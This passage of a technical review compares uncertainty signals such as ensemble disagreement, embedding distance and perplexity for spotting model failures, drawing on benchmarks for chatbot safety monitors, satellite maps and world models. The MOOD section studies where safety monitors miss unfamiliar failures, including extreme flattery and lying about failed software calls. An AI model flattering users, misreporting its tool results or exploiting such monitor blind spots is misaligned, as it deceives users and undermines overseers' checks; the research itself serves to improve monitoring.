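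Training pairs of networks on different resamples, with a penalty for disagreeing, cut the share of flipped predictions on one dataset from 16.1% to 5.7% without any new labels. Fewer flips therefore don't show that a model has learned more about the inputs. When testing what causes flips, a developer should change the data or the labels and keep the training method the same.

These studies used different models and data, so they can't show how common each cause is. A better test would apply all four checks to one set of inputs whose predictions changed.

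Such a test also needs a control group. Developers pick these messages because the first few runs disagreed, so a second set of runs will tend to agree more even if nothing has changed. If each run has a 10% chance of giving the minority prediction, five new runs will disagree only 41% of the time, so a fix that seems to stop 59% of the flips may have done nothing. The developer also has to retrain on the original data with new seeds and count how many flips disappear without the fix.

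## The signals compared and combined on the same inputs

Researchers usually test one signal at a time, with their own models and data, so scores from different papers are hard to compare. Feng and colleagues ran several detectors on the same conversations. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), tests monitors that read chatbot conversations and flag the unsafe ones.

### The MOOD benchmark

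A fair test needs failures unlike anything in the monitor's training data. Existing safety classifiers are hard to test this way because their developers have usually trained them on huge collections of known failures. Feng's team therefore trained their own classifiers on 85,164 conversations that excluded seven kinds of failure, such as extreme flattery and lying about failed software calls, and used those seven kinds as the test sets. The base model's pretraining text may have included similar material, so these failures are unfamiliar only relative to the safety training.

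The team set each threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, then averaged each monitor's recall across the seven test sets. The table shows results for the monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with about nine billion weights.

| Monitor | Average recall on unfamiliar failures | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
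| Ensemble of five classifiers | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Classifier and self-reported certainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| Classifier and perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Classifier and Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Classifier, perplexity and Mahalanobis distance | 45.7% | 97.8% |

The classifier alone caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of familiar kinds, but less than half that percentage of unfamiliar kinds. Adding distance recovered only a small part of the loss.

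Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Feng's team found that perplexity works well when many tokens are unusual, as in a flattering answer, and poorly when only a few are. For example, if 95 tokens have a probability of 1/2 and five have a probability of 1/64, the perplexity is about 2.4, only slightly higher than the 2.0 it would be if all 100 had a probability of 1/2.

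The team combined two detectors by multiplying the distance by a constant and adding the result to the classifier's score. Suppose the constant is 0.05 and the threshold is 6. A conversation with a classifier score of 2 stays below the threshold at a distance of 60 (2 + 3 = 5) and exceeds it at a distance of 100 (2 + 5 = 7). The team chose the largest constant that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they needed no examples of the unfamiliar failures.

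Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised recall on all six base models tested, by 2.6 to 7.6 percentage points. Adding perplexity as well raised recall further on four of them and lowered it on the other two. With both detectors, a monitor based on a 1.5-billion-parameter model caught 36.7% of the failures, slightly more than the 36.0% that a 32-billion-parameter classifier caught without either detector.

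The gain depends heavily on which embedding the developer uses. The 44.8% came from the last token's embedding in the fine-tuned classifier. With the same token's embedding from the original pretrained model, average recall was only 39.4%, barely better than the classifier alone. The threshold matters too. In a separate comparison, adding distance gained about 1 point when the team allowed 0.5% false alarms and about 12 points when they allowed 2%. (That comparison lists slightly different recall at the 1% rate, so its figures are approximate.)

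### Why the ensemble didn't help

Feng's team used the highest of the five classifiers' scores, hoping that at least one classifier would score an unfamiliar failure highly. They didn't measure disagreement directly, so the ensemble result is weaker evidence against seed divergence than it appears.

Suppose the members give one conversation unsafe probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and all give another 0.9. The highest score is 0.9 for both conversations, although the members disagree sharply about the first and agree on the second. The variance or the mutual information would distinguish the two, but the team tested neither measure.

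Taking the highest score also produces more false alarms. If five independent members each flagged 1% of safe conversations, the ensemble would flag 4.9% of them, so the developer would have to raise the threshold. The extra false alarms are worth accepting only if the members catch different failures. Feng's team found that their members' outputs were highly correlated, which made the ensemble similar to a single classifier. The team had fine-tuned all five members from one pretrained model using LoRA, which trains relatively few weights.

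The ensemble had slightly higher recall than a single classifier on Qwen2.5 7B (33.5% against 32.0%). MOOD is therefore good evidence that this kind of ensemble adds little, but much weaker evidence about ensembles with separate pretraining or about other measures of disagreement.

### How many flags are right

Suppose a monitor that combines the classifier with distance has 45% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. In 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are failures, it would flag 45 failures and 99 of the 9,900 harmless conversations, so 45 of its 144 flags, or 31%, would be right. The classifier alone, with 38.8% recall and the same false alarm rate, would be right in about 39 of 138 flags, or 28%. Adding distance therefore finds about six more failures without adding false alarms, as long as the harmless conversations are all familiar.

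Now suppose that 200 of the harmless conversations are in Swahili.

| Monitor | Failures flagged | Swahili false alarms | Other false alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance added | 45 | 197 | 97 | 13% |
| The same, with 20 Swahili examples in the reference set | 45 | 15 | 97 | 29% |

The second row uses the 7.6% rate that Feng's team measured after this addition. The repair is easy once someone has noticed the problem and checked that the conversations are harmless. But real traffic contains many small groups of unusual conversations, and each may need its own examples.

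### SHRUG-FM and satellite images

*SHRUG-FM* (Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues, 2025) gives disagreement a larger role in a combination of signals used to decide when to withhold a map of burned land, floods or landslides. The maps come from networks that use a small foundation model, with about 23 million weights, pretrained on satellite images of 250,000 locations.

The system draws on three kinds of signal:

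- **Input novelty.** It compares features such as elevation and forest cover with those of the pretraining locations, and measures how many pretraining locations lie nearby.
- **Embedding novelty.** It groups the pretraining embeddings into 64 clusters and measures how far a new embedding lies from the nearest centre. It also measures how much closer that centre is than the others.
- **Predictive uncertainty.** It computes the average entropy and the mutual information of an ensemble.

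The second embedding measure is the "nearest centroid distance deficit". If an image's embedding lies at distances of 1, 4 and 5 from three cluster centroids, the deficit is (4 + 5) − 2 × 1 = 7. At distances of 3, 3.5 and 4, it is only (3.5 + 4) − 2 × 3 = 1.5, because the embedding doesn't clearly belong to any cluster. A low value indicates an unfamiliar image.

The team trained a small decision tree to combine the signals and predict whether a map would fail. A map failed if its F1 score was below 0.6, or below 0.5 for landslides. The F1 score combines the share of marked pixels that are correct with the share of affected pixels that the map marks. The table shows the failure rate among the half of the test images that each method ranked as most reliable.

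| Method | Fires | Floods | Landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 33% | 21% | 53% |
| Distance to nearest cluster | 23.6% | 21.1% | 55.9% |
| Distance deficit | 18.3% | 22.8% | 52.9% |
| Average entropy | 24.4% | 11.0% | 47.1% |
| Mutual information | 13.7% | 10.8% | 41.2% |
| SHRUG-FM | 9.0% | 10.7% | 42.5% |

SHRUG-FM clearly did best on fires and about equalled mutual information on the other tasks. The landslide test has only 68 images, so the difference on that task is less than one image. When the system had to keep 75% of the images, SHRUG-FM was no longer the best method on fires or floods and only tied with mutual information on landslides. But it had the lowest failure rate on all three tasks when Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues averaged over all possible shares of images kept.

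The team also retrained the tree without some of the signals. These figures are areas under the curve of failure rate against the share of images kept, so lower is better.

| Signals the tree could use | Fires | Floods | Landslides |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 0.160 | 0.114 | 0.392 |
| Ensemble and embeddings | 0.130 | 0.104 | 0.381 |
| Ensemble only | 0.138 | 0.104 | 0.412 |
| Embeddings only | 0.198 | 0.210 | 0.494 |
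| Input features only | 0.351 | 0.205 | 0.604 |

Most of the combined performance came from the ensemble. Adding embedding distance improved results slightly on fires and landslides, but the gain was smaller than the variation across 30 repeated runs. Adding the input features made results worse on all three tasks. The team suggests that these features add noise when training data are scarce, but keeps them because they help analysts understand why the system withheld a map.

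How often the tree uses a signal can also be a misleading measure of the signal's value. The density of nearby pretraining locations appeared in every flood tree, yet the trees that couldn't use any input features did better.

### Why the benchmarks favour different signals

Distance helped more than the ensemble in MOOD, but the reverse was true in SHRUG-FM. Their different targets probably explain part of this. MOOD's failures were unfamiliar by design, while SHRUG-FM had to find bad maps, even of familiar terrain. SHRUG-FM also used mutual information instead of the highest score, and for fires it trained its ensemble members on different resamples of the data, which makes them more diverse than changing the seed alone would.

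*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* compares an ensemble of five networks with a method whose uncertainty depends on distance in embedding space, using the same data and basic network for both. The networks, which aren't foundation models, predict air pressure and friction on car bodies. All of them were trained on cars with sloping backs.

| Task | Distance-based uncertainty | Ensemble disagreement |
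|---|---|---|
| Detecting a slightly different body style (AUROC) | 0.452 | 0.562 |
| Detecting estate cars (AUROC) | 0.684 | 0.883 |
| Ranking errors across the surface of a familiar car (correlation) | 0.612 | 0.549 |

Here disagreement was better at detecting unfamiliar cars, and distance was better at finding errors. This is the reverse of what their definitions might suggest. Both methods also reacted too weakly. On estate cars, the ensemble's pressure error rose by 35%, but its disagreement rose by only 11%.

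Combining the two signals with a fixed formula is risky. Vakalis (2026) tested this in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, using networks that predict what will happen after a sequence of actions (world models). Five predictors with different seeds shared a pretrained vision model, DINOv2, and predicted the movements of a simulated robot. Weighting disagreement and distance equally slightly improved the ranking of the predictors' errors. Vakalis then applied the same formula to two other families of world model.

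| Correlation with prediction error | Disagreement | Distance | Equal-weight combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 models | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 |
| LeWorldModel models | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 |

The combination did worse than disagreement alone on both. A developer should therefore choose the weights separately for each model, as Feng's team did. Vazhentsev and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tested a hybrid of distance and answer probability on language models. Its advantage mostly shrank when its training labels came from other tasks.

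### Four combinations of density and disagreement

One can sort inputs by whether their embeddings lie in a dense or sparse region and whether models with different seeds agree. Each combination has a natural interpretation, but some of these interpretations have much stronger evidence than others.

| Embedding | Seeds | Natural interpretation | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Agree | The models have learned the answer | Errors are less likely, but shared errors remain |
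| Dense | Diverge | The input is ambiguous or near a boundary | Plausible, with indirect evidence |
| Sparse | Agree | The models generalize correctly, or share a mistake | Both can happen, and the signals can't tell them apart |
| Sparse | Diverge | The models lack relevant data | Sparse regions do show more disagreement, but whether data would help is mostly conjecture |

**High embedding density with low disagreement** is the safest combination. Vakalis found that disagreement ranked errors fairly well near the training data (correlation 0.678), so low disagreement there usually went with low error. SHRUG-FM's example decision tree for burned land accepts a map only if the embedding is familiar and the mutual information is low. But the jaw-pain message would also be in this group, and neither signal can detect that kind of error.

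Models can diverge on an input even when its embedding lies in a dense region. The vague headache message fits this case if one counts labels instead of comparing probabilities. Gomez and colleagues found more disagreement between models on texts that also divided human annotators, which supports this interpretation, but they didn't measure embedding density, so placing those texts in a dense region is a guess. Conflicting training labels could produce the same pattern. Feature collapse could too, if the model that supplies the reference embeddings gives an unfamiliar input nearly the same embedding as a familiar one while other models handle it differently.

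Ambiguity is a more likely explanation when the average entropy is high. If the average entropy is low, the developer should suspect another cause and run the checks for inputs whose predictions flip.

**Sparse and agreeing.** The distance-based monitor flagged 492 of Feng's 500 harmless Swahili conversations. No member of the ensemble scored any of them above the threshold, so the ensemble correctly flagged none.

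The same five classifiers also missed an average of 63% of the unfamiliar failures. Not all of those failures had unusual embeddings, but the result shows that classifiers can agree and still be badly wrong on new kinds of input. Vakalis found a correlation of only 0.027 between disagreement and error when the robot's actions were random, which made them less like the training data. Agreement in a sparse region is therefore poor evidence that an answer is right. There are also theoretical reasons to expect models to agree even when they lack the relevant knowledge.

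Low density combined with disagreement between models best fits the usual idea of missing knowledge. In *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026), disagreement between models increased as density fell and was concentrated in the sparsest part of the data, though the study used tabular data rather than text. D'Amour's image classifiers also disagreed much more on objects in unusual settings.

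This alone does not show that more data would help. The only way to test that is to retrain with relevant examples, which may have to come from a different source, as in the hidden-bit example.

Developers partly choose the boundaries between the groups, since adding reference examples can move inputs from the sparse group to the dense one. The share of familiar inputs flagged also depends on how the two signals are combined. If each signal independently flags 5% of these inputs, 9.75% exceed at least one threshold and only 0.25% exceed both.

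The signals aren't independent. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues note that unusual terrain can lead to unusual embeddings and then to higher predictive uncertainty. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared a wide range of uncertainty methods on ImageNet and found none that gave a pair of cleanly separated estimates. The four groups are therefore more useful for deciding what to check next, and it would be a mistake to treat them as four distinct causes.

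### What each signal costs

The signals differ in how much of the model a developer has to control.

| Signal | Access | Extra training | Extra work per input | Labels needed to compute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | Activations and a reference set | None | Very little | None, unless it uses classes |
| Five fine-tuned models | Weights | Four more fine-tuning runs | Four more model runs | Fine-tuning labels |
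| Several pretraining seeds | Pretraining data and code | Several pretraining runs | One run per extra model | None, unless the models are classifiers |
| Variation in fine-tuning scores | Weights | Several fine-tuning runs | None | Fine-tuning and test labels |
| A learned combination such as SHRUG-FM | Activations, reference data and an ensemble | The ensemble and a small tree | The ensemble's runs | Fine-tuning labels, also used to mark failures |
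| Resampling | An interface | None | One answer per sample | None |

The variation in fine-tuning scores can't flag a particular message, so it requires no compute per input. Comparing the runs' individual predictions can flag one, but it takes as much compute as an ensemble.

Measuring distance takes the least computation, but it requires access that many users don't have. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) excluded density methods because the tested models' developers had released the weights but not the training data. That seems too strict, since a user with the weights can build a reference set from other examples, as Nautiyal's team did.

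Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues suggest that developers publish cluster centres and summaries of the pretraining data with a foundation model. Users would then have a useful reference set without downloading and processing the original data.

Small ensembles also give noisy estimates. For ideal independent samples from a Gaussian, *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* gives the relative error of an estimated standard deviation as about

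$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(S-1)}} ,$$

where S is the number of samples. That is 35% with five models, and halving it would take 17. The study's alternative, dropout, trained only one model but ran it 20 times per input, for an error of 16%. The distance-based method needed one model and one run. These costs are manageable for small models. Feng's team ran all their experiments on a single A100, a graphics processor for data centres, with models of up to 32 billion weights.

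Every method needs labels for testing, even one that computes its score without them. A developer who has labels of known failures should also consider training on them. When Feng's team trained the Gemma 2 9B classifier on six of the seven left-out kinds of failure and tested it on the remaining one, recall averaged about 52% across the seven tests. That was higher than for any combination with a distance score, although some of the gain came from similarities between the test sets. Distance scores remain useful for failures that no one has labelled yet.

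### When the model is available only through an interface

A user who can only send text to a chatbot can't compute its embeddings or change its training seed, but can still ask the same question several times, rephrase it, or compare chatbots from different developers.

*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) uses the agreement between outputs to decide how far to trust an answer. It also defines "deceptiveness" as the share of wrong answers among those that dominate the vote on a question. If the correct answer dominates on 80 questions and a wrong one on 10, the deceptiveness is 10/90, or about 11%. A stricter voting threshold can remove answers with weak support, but not a wrong answer that gets every vote. Estimating deceptiveness requires questions with known answers.

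Another option is to change the examples in the prompt. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) does this to imitate a deep ensemble, because it used models whose weights couldn't be varied. The resulting disagreement shows how much an answer depends on the examples but, like resampling, it can't replace a comparison of training seeds.

Chatbots from different developers are more likely than copies of one model to differ in what they have learned. They also differ in design, training data and instructions, so their disagreement isn't seed divergence. A weak chatbot can disagree with a strong one just because it is weak. Still, Eisenstein's results suggest that comparing separately pretrained models will reveal some errors that copies of one model share.

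The user could also embed the questions with a separate open model and measure their distance from a set of ordinary questions. This can detect a change in the kind of questions people ask. But the score doesn't depend on which chatbot answers, so it can't show what a particular chatbot has failed to learn.

If the interface returns token probabilities, the user can combine them with repeated answers into a score. How well such scores work can vary a lot between types of question. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that one of them, Semantic Density, had a prediction-rejection ratio of 0.644 in one of four settings and between 0.379 and 0.427 in the other three. A user should therefore test the score on labelled questions from the intended use, and test it again if the kind of question changes.
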